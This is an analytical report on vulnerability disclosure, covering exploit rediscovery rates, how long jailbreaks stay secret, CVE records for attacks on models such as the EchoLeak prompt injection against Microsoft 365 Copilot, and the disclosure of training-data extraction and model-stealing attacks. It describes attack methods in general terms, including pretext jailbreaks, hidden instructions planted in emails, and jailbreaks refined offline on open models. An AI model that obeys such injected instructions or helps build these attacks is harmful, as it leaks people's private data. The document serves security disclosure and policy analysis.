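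These figures are revised. The original estimate was 15% to 20% within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Critics then found mistakes. Two of the researchers, Herr and Schneier, explained in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017) that many of Chrome's "duplicates" had come from Google's automatic testing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Herr and colleagues had also suggested in their original abstract that flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use. They withdrew this claim because nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows which flaws they hold.

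A small annual rate can add up. If the chance of rediscovery is *p* each year, a flaw stays secret for *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*t*, so the chance that someone else has found it by then is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*

| Rate *p* | Origin | Found by others within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, one-year rate | 25% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised total | 49% |
| 15% | Low end of the original estimate, since revised | 56% |
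| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android only | 71% |

Only the first of these is an annual rate. Herr and colleagues measured the share of flaws with a second report, mostly in the short period between the first report and the patch. People have little reason to report a flaw once it is patched, and criminals who find one may never report it, so the true rate could be higher. However, the formula assumes that the risk stays the same every year. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second report within a month. At that monthly rate, 58% would have had one within a year, but only 10.2% did. Patches explain some of the slowdown. People probably also find the easy flaws quickly, leaving the difficult ones.

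The 25% figure also fits poorly with Ablon and Bogart's other results. They estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after the initial discovery of its flaw, and that a quarter last no more than about a year and a half. If the risk were constant, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about half of exploits ended within five years (1 − e^(−5/6.9) ≈ 52%), which is close to the result from Herr and colleagues' rate. The annual figure may be lower because a stockpile accumulates flaws that have already proved hard to find. The two studies' results for a newly discovered flaw are therefore closer than their headline figures.

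The BUSBY study is probably the more relevant of the two to a government, since the group developed working exploits from its flaws, as an intelligence agency would. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and may be unusual. The data also show only when flaws became public, so they would miss a foreign agency that found one of BUSBY's flaws and used it secretly.

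The Shadow Brokers leak allows a small check on how often others rediscover real NSA flaws. Herr and colleagues note that, of five serious flaws in the leak, one had already been found in use and patched by the supplier. That is 20%, but nobody knows how representative the five were. The leak also shows that exploits can be stolen. WannaCry's creators did not need to find the Windows flaw, because somebody had stolen the exploit and published it.

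Herr told CyberScoop that a high rediscovery rate meant the government should keep fewer flaws or examine them more carefully. That advice seems right even at the lower revised rate, particularly for products as common as Windows. The case for keeping a flaw is stronger when few people use the product and the government expects to need the flaw only briefly.

### Buying and selling exploits

Some people who find flaws sell them to governments or criminals, who usually pay more than the software's maker would. In 2019, for example, the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Software makers run bounty programs partly to compete with these buyers.

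Much of an exploit's price reflects scarcity and demand, because exploits are often quick to develop. Ablon and Bogart found that BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. They thought that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. But the exploits BUSBY had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average, so a buyer who wants a long-lived exploit may do better to develop one. They found no statistically significant predictor of a flaw's lifespan among the characteristics they examined, such as its type or the platform it affected.

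### AI and the life of secret flaws

These studies predate AI systems that find flaws in large amounts of code with little human help. If defenders can search their own products this way, a flaw that an agency expected to keep for seven years might not last nearly as long.

Mosk tested part of this idea using Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was much better at finding and exploiting flaws than any public one, and Chinese firms could not get it. Mosk compared 13 firms that had access, including IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after. Disclosures by firms with access rose by about 120% relative to those by the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month.

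Many of these flaws had probably existed for some time. Mosk couldn't see when a flaw first entered the code, so as a proxy for age he counted flaws that affected more product versions than usual. Disclosures of these rose by nearly 80%. An attacker might have held old flaws for years, so removing them at least threatens existing stockpiles.

Mosk also measured a "disclosure gap", the number of days from when a CNA reserves a CVE ID to when the record is published. Suppliers usually reserve an ID when they accept a report or confirm a flaw. For the firms with access, the median gap fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that they were publishing new discoveries rather than clearing out old reports.

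A shorter gap does not necessarily mean that a flaw was secret for less time. The gap begins only when the supplier reserves an ID, so for EternalBlue it would leave out the years when the NSA knew about the flaw and Microsoft did not. A supplier that finds a flaw itself may also wait until the fix is ready before reserving an ID, which would make the gap short however long the fix took.

Exploitation is a better test, because attackers should have had fewer zero-days to use if the firms were removing flaws that attackers already held. The share of the firms' disclosed flaws that attackers had exploited before publication did fall, by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and 60% relative to large firms elsewhere. But the number of such flaws did not change from about four a month across all the firms. Four zero-days make up 1.1% of roughly 380 disclosures but only 0.5% of 850, so the additional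 disclosures alone would cut the share by more than half.

Mosk therefore doesn't claim that the firms got to attackers' flaws first. He points out that before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in those six months, and that with so few cases even a large fall would be hard to detect. The study shows that AI can remove many flaws that attackers were not using. It should become clearer with more time whether AI also shortens the life of the flaws they do hold.

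Defenders also have a growing collection of unpublished flaws. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month. The partners presumably intend to fix the rest, but until they do, a leaked list of those flaws could be as useful to attackers as the Shadow Brokers' files were.

### Would an attack on a model stay secret?

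The argument about rediscovery assumes that an exploit can go unused for years and still work. An attack on a model is much less certain to keep working that long, and whether it does depends mostly on who runs the model.

An attacker who uses a jailbreak on ChatGPT sends the whole attack to OpenAI, which can store and examine it, whereas an attacker who uses EternalBlue sends nothing to Microsoft. The risk of discovery therefore grows with each use as well as with time. If the developer has a 2% chance of noticing each use, it has about a 64% chance of noticing at least one of 50 uses (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The real chance could be much lower, since a developer receives far too many messages for people to read, and a classifier may miss an attack that looks like ordinary conversation. But an agency with a valuable jailbreak would still have good reason to use it sparingly.

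Developers also replace their models often. Mosk notes that Anthropic released versions of Claude Opus on 5 February, 16 April and 28 May 2026. Each new version may resist an attack that worked on the last one, even if nobody at the company knew about the attack. Ablon and Bogart found that software developers sometimes removed a flaw by accident while rewriting code. This probably happens more often with models, because retraining can change the response to almost any input. The holder of an attack has to test it again after each release, and every test on a hosted service gives the developer another chance to see it.

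Jailbreaks can transfer between different companies' models, which suggests that some attacks also survive retraining. The holder of an unreported attack might therefore keep a general method and use it to write a new jailbreak for each version of a model. The method would be worth more than any single jailbreak, and a developer who blocked one jailbreak would not necessarily discover the method.

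The large supply of public jailbreaks makes most secret ones less valuable. Someone who wants a chatbot to write a phishing email has little reason to pay for a private method if a free one works. Disclosing one jailbreak protects people only slightly if there are plenty of others, which resembles Ablon and Bogart's point about software with many flaws. But the large supply also weakens the case for keeping a jailbreak secret. The exceptions are probably jailbreaks for the best-protected uses, such as help with biological weapons, where UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find universal jailbreaks. As those protections improve, jailbreaks that defeat them become scarcer and more worth keeping.

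Open-weight models are the closest equivalent to Windows in this respect. Anyone can download a copy, which never changes, and attack it offline with no company watching. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if it will stay in a product forever because nobody maintains it any more. An attack on a downloaded model can last just as long if somebody still uses that version.

Someone who runs their own copy of a model has little use for a secret jailbreak, though, because they can usually fine-tune the refusals away. A secret attack is more valuable against somebody else's system that runs the same model. Suppose a company downloads an open model to screen job applications or detect intruders on camera. An attacker can refine an input on their own copy until it works, then use it once against the company. The model's developer would see neither the preparation nor the attack. An attacker can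 also develop a jailbreak on open models and try only the finished version on a hosted one, as Zou and colleagues did. This leaves fewer traces in the host's logs.

### Evidence that people hold such attacks

There is reasonable evidence that criminals use attacks on models before anyone reports them. In 2018, for instance, they used invisible characters against Microsoft's filters, about three years before research on the technique was published. Criminals also sell access to chatbots that will help with fraud or malicious software. In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, Zilong Lin and colleagues examined 212 of these services and identified 182 prompts that got around the protections of commercial models. Some of the services instead used models with few restrictions, which needed no jailbreak. It is unclear how many of the prompts were original, since a seller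 can easily copy one from a public forum.

There is less evidence about states. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attempts to break into about thirty organisations. The attackers got past the model's refusals partly by claiming to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences. They evidently had a working jailbreak that they had not reported, but it was simple enough that many people could have thought of it. In January 2025 Google had said that some state-backed hackers tried publicly available jailbreaks on Gemini without success. Neither report suggests that states are stockpiling advanced attacks.

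No public evidence shows that any government keeps a collection of attacks on models comparable to the NSA's collection of software exploits. No known leak has revealed one, and the studies of rediscovery contain no attacks on models, so nobody can calculate how often two parties find the same jailbreak. But this is weak evidence that no such collection exists. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) found that most databases of AI incidents rely on news reports rather than submissions from the organisations involved, and a secret attack that worked would rarely make the news. One of the databases the paper lists does use anonymous reports, but it has only 32 entries.

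If a US agency found such an attack, it is unclear whether the equities process would apply. The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components that someone could exploit, which seems to cover weaknesses in a model. But the definition excludes the misuse of available features, and an agency could argue that a jailbreak is just misuse, since it consists of typing text into a chatbot. The process is also meant for flaws that the supplier does not know about. Every developer knows that its models have jailbreaks, though it may not know the particular one an agency has found.

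The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies share known AI vulnerabilities with companies "as appropriate", through existing channels for software flaws. This would help with flaws an agency is willing to disclose, but it does not settle who decides whether to disclose the others. The official report for 2023 does not specify whether any of the 39 disclosed flaws was in a model.

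## Adversarial attacks that did receive a CVE ID

Most attacks on models never reach the CVE list, even when no one is hiding them. A few have, and three of them suggest what a CNA needs before it will assign an ID. The three are an evasion of a spam filter, a fake face that unlocked a phone, and a prompt injection against an office assistant.

### Proofpoint's spam filter

Proofpoint Email Protection filters a company's incoming mail. One of its components, MLX, is a machine-learning model that scores messages for spam. The product wrote details of the scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* describes how an attacker could collect enough scores to train a copy of the model, study the copy, and write emails that the real filter would score favourably. This is another case of transfer, except that the attacker trains the second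 model on the first one's scores.

The finders presented the attack at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019 and published their code. MITRE, which assigns IDs when no other CNA covers a product, published the record on 30 March 2020 and rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 (low). The rating counts the leak of information about the model as a small loss of confidentiality, but it doesn't count the spam that gets through as a result as a loss of integrity. If MITRE had also counted a small loss of integrity, the score would have been 4.8 (medium).

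Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that the technique works but disputes its importance. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scores in real time for each recipient. MLX played no part in blocking viruses or other malware. The researchers had copied an interim score, which the product did not use directly to block spam.

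Proofpoint recommended a setting that rejects mail to non-existent addresses, because the bounce messages for such mail could carry the scores back to the sender. Customers could also stop the product from adding the header. Both measures hide the scores without changing the model. Proofpoint did not announce a repaired version, and it classed the remedy as temporary in its severity rating.

A customer who read the advisory could therefore protect themselves in an afternoon, but a vulnerability scanner would have been little help. MITRE's record lists the vendor, product and version as "n/a" and gives the product's name only in the description. A version number wouldn't have helped much anyway, since Proofpoint considered every version affected and the risk depended on the customer's settings. Proofpoint also swapped two digits of the CVE ID in its advisory's heading, so anyone who searched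 for that number would have looked for the wrong flaw.

### Face ID

Apple's Face ID unlocks an iPhone when it recognises the owner's face. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019) disclosed that a three-dimensional likeness of the owner might also unlock the phone, and credited Wish Wu, a researcher at the Chinese payments company Ant Financial. Apple fixed the problem by improving the machine-learning models behind Face ID, and released the new models with iOS 13 on 19 September 2019.

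Wu planned to speak about bypassing Face ID at the Black Hat Asia conference that March, but his employer, Ant Financial, asked him to withdraw, according to Arab News' *Cyber researcher pulls public talk on hacking Apple’s Face ID*. Ant Financial's payment service, Alipay, relied on Face ID. Wu said his method worked only on the iPhone X, under certain conditions, and failed on the newer XS and XS Max, according to 9to5Mac's *Cyber researcher cancels Black Hat conference appearance claiming to ’bypass Face ID’* (2019). It is unclear whether the talk and the CVE record concern the same attack, though the finder and the target are the same.

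Apple is a CNA and assigned the ID itself. A mailing-list archive, Openwall (2019), holds Apple's advisory of 27 September with the ID already in it, while CIRCL's *CVE-2019-8760 (GCVE-0-2019-8760)* (2019) dates the record to 18 December, 82 days later. The current rules allow 72 hours. (CIRCL is Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.)

For a defender, this is the most conventional of the three records. *CVE-2019-8760* (2019), the entry from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives a severity of 6.8 and lists every iOS version before 13.0 as vulnerable. A company that manages its staff's phones can find the outdated ones and require the update, as it would for a buffer overflow.

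Apple can't tell how completely the update works. "Improving" a model suggests that fewer likenesses will fool it, but a better likeness might still do so. Apple also said that a random person has a one in a million chance of unlocking someone's phone, but that figure doesn't apply to a person who builds a copy of the owner's head.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, documents and chats. Researchers at Aim Security spent about three months working out how it operated, their chief technology officer told Fortune (2025). They found that an outsider could send an employee an innocent-looking email containing hidden instructions. Copilot might later read and follow them, passing private data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

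Aim Security's *EchoLeak* explains that the attack could leak anything in the model's context at the time, including the chat history and any company files that Copilot had fetched. The attack got past several of the product's protections. Aim Security calls it the first attack of its kind on a widely used product that requires no action by the victim. Willison's (2025) *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Those products could all read private data, take in an attacker's text and send information out.

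Aim Security warned Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May, as The Decoder reports, and delayed publication until 11 June. According to the copy of the record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), Microsoft reserved the ID on 9 April. Mosk's "disclosure gap" would therefore be 63 days in this case, although Microsoft had known of the flaw for about five months.

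Microsoft assigned the ID and described the flaw in one sentence, as "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. It rated the severity 9.3 (critical). NIST scored it 7.5 because its analysts counted only the loss of confidentiality and no effects beyond the vulnerable component. Copilot has no version numbers that customers would recognise, and the version field contains only a dash.

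Customers had nothing to install to fix the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports Microsoft's statement that it had closed the flaw, that nobody had exploited it, and that it was publishing the CVE record purely for transparency. This followed the policy Microsoft had announced the year before, in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), of publishing CVE records for its cloud services. Microsoft has since restated the policy as applying even when customers need not act. It used the same wording for another Copilot flaw in 2026, CVE-2026-26129. OpenAI also fixed the flaws in ChatGPT agent on its own servers, but published no CVE ID.

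A security team could still use the Copilot record. Companies could already set Copilot to ignore outside emails or label sensitive documents so that it would not use them, and the critical rating was a good reason to do so. The record would have been more useful with the dates of exposure, which the CVE format allows. Without them, a team searching old mail for signs of the attack had to guess how far back to go.

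### What an ordinary jailbreak lacks

| | Proofpoint | Face ID | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Evasion with a copied model | Evasion with a 3D likeness | Prompt injection |
| Assigned by | MITRE | Apple | Microsoft |
| Severity | 3.7 | 6.8 | 9.3 (NIST: 7.5) |
| Weakness type | CWE-697, incorrect comparison | CWE-287, authentication | CWE-74, injection |
| Remedy | Settings that hide the scores | Better models in iOS 13 | Changes on Microsoft's servers |
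| Customer's part | Change the settings | Install the update | None required |

These three flaws differ in two ways from a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write a phishing email. Each flaw is in one named product that one company can change, whereas a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, as Inception did. Each flaw also has a remedy that the supplier was willing to endorse, though Proofpoint's is partial. A developer who blocks a jailbreak can usually claim only to have blocked that one.

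These differences are matters of degree, since OpenAI owns ChatGPT and can retrain it. Whether a product makes a security promise probably matters more. A phone lock is supposed to admit only the owner, and an office assistant is supposed to keep a company's files from outsiders. An attack on either one clearly breaks that promise, and the victim is someone other than the attacker. In an ordinary jailbreak, the user gets text he asked for, and nobody loses data or control of a machine at that point. The developer has a policy against the text, but a CNA has to decide whether it is a security policy or just a content rule.

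The CVE Program recommends against treating behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact (rule 4.1.2). Its examples of an impact are greater access for an attacker, reduced availability of the target, and other violations of security policy. A jailbreak that makes a customer-service assistant reveal another customer's address clearly qualifies. The phishing email might qualify, but only as a violation of security policy and only if the CNA takes a broad view.

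### Rules on detection and on technology

Proofpoint's promise is the weakest of the three, because nobody expects a spam filter to catch all spam. Rule 4.1.7 of the 2024 CNA rules mostly keeps detection bypasses out of CVE unless a product claims to catch a specific pattern. The rule presumably exists because detectors miss things every day. Without it, an antivirus company might need a new ID for each new virus its product missed.

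Under this rule, an email that got past Proofpoint's filter would not qualify for an ID by itself. The exposed scores are a better candidate, because they helped outsiders defeat the filter and Proofpoint could have kept them private. MITRE's severity rating fits this reading, as does the reworded rule of August 2026 (now 4.1.6), which makes an exception when a detector's implementation has a specific flaw. The record remains valid in any case, because the program does not apply rule changes to existing records.

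The Copilot attack also got past detectors, but Microsoft did not need to treat this as the vulnerability, because the attack leaked private data. That leak would have been a vulnerability even if Copilot had no detectors. Face ID is harder to classify because it could be called a detector of its owner's face, but people use it as a lock. The program's advice on physical attacks also makes an exception for products with a security feature that defends against them.

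Whether rule 4.1.7 covers a jailbreak depends largely on what the developer has claimed. If a company advertised that its chatbot removes invisible characters from every message, and somebody got such characters through, the claim would be specific enough for the rule to apply. A general statement that the chatbot refuses harmful requests probably would not be, which gives developers a reason to keep their claims vague.

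Under Rule 4.2.3, a CNA can't base a decision about an ID solely on the type of technology. It can't reject the Face ID flaw simply because the fault lay in a trained model, and it shouldn't assign an ID to every odd output just because the product uses AI. It can still refuse an ID for a jailbreak on the grounds that it has no security impact or merely bypasses a detector, since those reasons would also apply to ordinary software.

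### NVIDIA's argument for IDs on applications and frameworks

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that assigning a CVE ID to an individual model is usually a mistake. NVIDIA sorts the proposals for such IDs into three groups. The first concerns flaws in the software that loads or serves the model, such as insecure file formats that run an attacker's code, and NVIDIA says the ID should go to that software. The second concerns tampering with weights or training data, which NVIDIA would mostly handle by checking where files come from. The third concerns statistical properties that all models share, including memorised training data and susceptibility to altered inputs. NVIDIA does not count these properties as vulnerabilities.

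NVIDIA compares the last group to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker uses crafted queries to extract data from a database a bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed the queries on. Similarly, according to NVIDIA, a model that misreads an altered stop sign is applying its parameters as trained, and the surrounding application should have restricted or checked the input.

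NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should have an ID:

1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific enough to this model that an ID would help users find and fix it?

Its answer to both is nearly always no. The exception is a model that somebody has deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour, because the poisoned weights are a particular file that people can track. The 2024 CNA rules are compatible with this, since rule 4.1.9 lets a CNA treat a product that somebody has modified to be malicious as a vulnerability. If an attacker uploaded a poisoned copy of a popular open model, for example, a CVE record could identify the file and include instructions to delete it and download the original.

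The Copilot record supports NVIDIA's position because Microsoft named the application, not the language model inside it. The application combined access to private files, emails from outside and a way to send data out, and Microsoft could change any of these without retraining a model. Proofpoint's case also fits fairly well, because NVIDIA attributes model copying to services that return overly detailed outputs, and Proofpoint's remedy was to hide the scores.

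Face ID is an exception, because Apple repaired the models and mentioned no change to the software around them. The answer to NVIDIA's first question is yes, because the system accepted a false face and so failed to secure the device. The answer to the second is also yes, because older versions of iOS had the flaw, iOS 13 fixed it, and users could learn from the ID which versions were affected. Apple assigned the ID to iOS and not to a weights file, as NVIDIA could point out, but this only shows that the ID for a model's flaw can be assigned to a product containing the model, not that the flaw was outside the model.

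The database comparison is also imperfect. Programmers have reliable ways to keep a user's text separate from database commands, so it is fair to blame an application that doesn't use them, but language models have no equivalent. Aim Security's technology chief told Fortune that the Copilot attack came from a fundamental design flaw in AI agents, which suggests that application developers are working around a problem they can't remove. An ID for the application is still useful because developers can limit the damage, but it doesn't identify the underlying fault.

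Rule 4.1.1 is a more direct problem for NVIDIA. Under it, if a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. So if a company publishes an open-weight model, finds that one version obeys hidden instructions far more often than the next, and calls this a vulnerability, other CNAs should give that judgment some deference, whatever NVIDIA thinks of IDs for models. But no one has to agree when a supplier denies that its product has a vulnerability, and MITRE's record stands although Proofpoint played down the flaw's importance.

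NVIDIA's reason for its own exception may also apply to models outside that exception, since people can identify and track any published weights file, whether or not somebody poisoned it on purpose. The practical difference is that users of a poisoned copy can usually switch to a clean one, while users of a model with an ordinary weakness may have no better version to use. When a better version does exist, as it did for Face ID, the attacker's intentions during training seem irrelevant to whether users need a record.

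NVIDIA's advice generally works well for hosted products and for models inside an application that one company controls, but less well for open-weight models, which thousands of applications may use. Giving each application its own CVE ID would be slow, and many of the developers would never hear of the flaw.

### How many records concern adversarial attacks?

These records are hard to count because CNAs file them under so many categories. None of the three records has a weakness type specific to machine learning. The NVD's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists the Proofpoint attack under "Incorrect Comparison", a category for ordinary programming mistakes, although CWE-1039 already covered maliciously altered inputs to automated recognition.

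Prompt injection has had its own category, CWE-1427, since 2024. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces the definition, which covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. In November 2026, CIRCL listed 29 records that used the category. One of them, for the open-source program DeepSeek-Reasonix, lists 53 affected versions and a fixed version, 2.53.0, as an ordinary software record would.

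The Copilot record is not among the 29. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that it originally came under CWE-77, command injection, the parent category of CWE-1427, and now comes under CWE-74, which is more general still. This may be because the guidance for CWE-1427 says that jailbreaks and instructions from untrusted third-party material might belong in other categories. That excludes much of what people usually mean by prompt injection, so CWE-1427 is a poor basis for counting prompt injection vulnerabilities.

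Reading the CVE descriptions works better. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), an AISec workshop paper, used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. Some agents proposed classifications and others criticised them. The system sorted each record into one of three groups, then matched the adversarial records to a NIST taxonomy of attacks.

| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
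|---|---|---|
| Non-AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |

The supply-chain group consists of traditional flaws in AI software, like the memory error in TensorFlow. Disclosures with adversarial implications increased from 2024, but disclosures of some attack types in NIST's taxonomy remained rare. The attacks themselves may not be rare, since a jailbreak without a CVE ID would not appear in the data.

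The figure of 670 is a rough estimate. If the system wrongly labelled one in a thousand of the other records as adversarial, about 127 of the 670 would be mistakes. The system could also miss attacks whose descriptions are as short as Microsoft's or Apple's, and Maugeri recommends that future studies read the full advisories as well.

A security vendor's count of "AI CVEs" can easily be far higher. Including supply-chain flaws triples the number, and a vendor might also include any flaw in a product with an AI feature, such as a mistake in a chatbot's login page. The largest difference comes from including flaws that AI tools discovered in ordinary software, which reflect how well AI finds bugs and have almost nothing to do with attacks on models. By mid-November 2026, the CVE list had gained about 52,000 more records that year than in all of 2025. If AI tools accounted for half of that increase,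 they would have added about 26,000 records in less than a year, nearly 40 times Maugeri's total for adversarial attacks over the whole period.

### OpenAI and Anthropic as temporary CNAs

The CVE Program made its main recent changes to handle this flood of AI-discovered flaws. In August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reported that the program had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status, which lets them assign IDs to flaws that their models find in certain software. They joined more than 530 other CNAs. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, which oversees the program, called it "a really big change" and said the pilot's purpose was to learn.

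The terms are in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. The pilot runs for six months and ends with a formal review. Participants act as researchers, so they may not assign an ID to a flaw in a product whose supplier is a CNA. If Claude finds a flaw in Windows, Anthropic has to leave the ID to Microsoft. If Claude finds one in an open-source library whose maintainers are not a CNA, Anthropic has to confirm the flaw with reproducible evidence and human checking, then tell the maintainers that they can choose a CNA. Anthropic can assign the ID after 72 hours if nobody else has.

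It is less clear whether the pilot covers flaws in the companies' own models. The terms don't mention jailbreaks, prompt injection or trained models. One sentence describes the pilot as focusing research on "frontier labs' products and applications that have achieved meaningful adoption", which, read literally, could include ChatGPT and Claude. But the detailed requirements include a link to a repository or download, ranges of released versions and proposed fixes, and they favour widely used software and suppliers who don't respond to reports. This suggests the pilot is meant for other people's software, which is also how Cybersecurity Dive describes it.

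The terms don't seem to forbid an ID for a flaw in a participant's own product, unless the company is also a supplier CNA. They recommend an ID for any publicly disclosed vulnerability that meets the program's criteria, however minor. If OpenAI followed this recommendation for its own products, a post like its 2025 account of the two flaws in ChatGPT agent would probably need to include CVE IDs. But the pilot doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish such flaws.

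The program's wider community has not prioritized flaws in models either. More than 700 people registered for its 30 July forum on AI and vulnerability discovery, and the notes (CVE Program, 2026) deal almost entirely with the volume and quality of reports about ordinary software. Prompt attacks appear once, in a list of other risks that some participants mentioned in a survey.

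## Private reports to vendors: extracting training data from ChatGPT

Apple and Microsoft assigned CVE IDs after researchers privately reported attacks on Face ID and Copilot. Many private reports about models never lead to a public record, so what the public learns depends on the finder, the vendor and any agreement between them. In a well-documented early case from 2023, a group of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

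### What the attack recovered

Language models memorise some of their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured how much of it an outsider could recover. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5, the model they tested in ChatGPT, to behave as an assistant, and at first it seemed to reveal almost none of its training data. Under the usual tests, only about 0.02% of its output was long passages copied from known web text.

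The researchers then found a kind of prompt that made the model stop responding like an assistant and produce text like that of ordinary web pages. Some of this text was training data. For about $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, program code and people's contact details. Of 15,000 outputs the researchers checked, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and addresses.

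OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers compared the outputs with nine terabytes of text from public collections. They counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) matched exactly. This missed many copied passages. When they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, while their own collection contained only 70. Everything they confirmed this way had been on the public web at some point. This makes the leak less serious than one from a private database, but it may still expose phone numbers that people have since taken down.

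An attacker with more money could probably have recovered much more training data. The researchers estimated the total at around a gigabyte, assuming ChatGPT would keep producing new passages roughly as a smaller open model did.

### From discovery to publication

The dates come from the researchers' blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, except for the early August entry, which comes from their paper.

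| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | Milad Nasr notices odd behaviour in ChatGPT while working on another paper |
| 31 July | The group finds ChatGPT's output in a public collection of training text |
| Early August | Other researchers discover the same behaviour but don't realise that the output is training data |
| 30 August | The group sends OpenAI a draft of its paper |
| 28 November | The group publishes |

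The group chose 90 days because it was a standard period in software security and would give OpenAI time to deal with the problem. The ChatGPT attack did not work on any other commercial model the group tried, so only OpenAI needed to act on it. The group also sent drafts to the developers of the open models in the study.

At least one of the other researchers had posted about the behaviour on Twitter four weeks before OpenAI received the draft. The embargo therefore kept secret only the fact that the behaviour revealed training data. Anyone could have worked this out by comparing such outputs with old web pages, though apparently nobody else did. The case also provides rare evidence about the rediscovery of attacks on models, since several people independently found the same behaviour within about a month. One case can't establish a rate, but it suggests that an attack that needs only a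 chat window may not stay secret for long.

By November the researchers believed it was safe to publish. They wanted to warn developers against using language models in privacy-sensitive products without "extreme safeguards". This warning was useful whether or not OpenAI had blocked the attack.

### What OpenAI changed

After publication, the news site 404 Media tried the attack on ChatGPT, which refused the request. Its article *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that OpenAI had patched the flaw. The researchers did not describe the change, but they had pointed out that a developer could easily train a model to refuse such prompts or filter them out. The patch may not have covered every copy of the model, since the attack apparently still worked when The Decoder's reporter tested a version of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud service at the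 time.

In their blog post, the researchers distinguished between patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability. The exploit was one kind of prompt, while the vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorised a large amount of text and that a user could make it stop acting as an assistant. Blocking the prompt did not remove the memorised text.

The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave the beginning of each one to two versions of GPT-3.5. The chat version continued the passage correctly only 3.5% of the time, while a version with less training as a conversational assistant did so 75% of the time. Both had evidently memorised the same text, but the chat training mostly hid it, so tests of the chat version before release could easily have missed the problem.

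Later work also suggests the underlying flaw remained. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's training as an assistant, and reports recovering thousands of training examples from commercial models such as ChatGPT.

This would have made a CVE record difficult to write. OpenAI could have marked a record for the particular prompt as fixed by November 2023, but a record for memorisation would probably still have had no complete fix. NVIDIA would object to either record if it named the model. A record for ChatGPT as a product could at least have given customers the date OpenAI blocked the prompt, which they never learned.

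### A defence before publication

A few months later, several of the same researchers reported a different flaw, in the programming interfaces through which companies sell access to their models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They also found the size of GPT-3.5's internal representations and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. The final layer is a small part of a model, and the researchers doubted that anyone could extend the attack directly to the rest. But OpenAI and Google treated such details as trade secrets, and few people had expected an outsider to obtain any of a commercial model's weights exactly.

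The accompanying blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. The group had known of the method since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. It built a working attack in November and notified companies in December. Google changed its interface after the 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the group published later that month.

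The researchers told every service they knew to be vulnerable about the attack, and also told several popular services that were not vulnerable, because a variant might work on them. They also asked OpenAI's permission before extracting any weights, confirmed the results with the company, and deleted the data. As part of the disclosure agreement, they did not publish the width of GPT-3.5.

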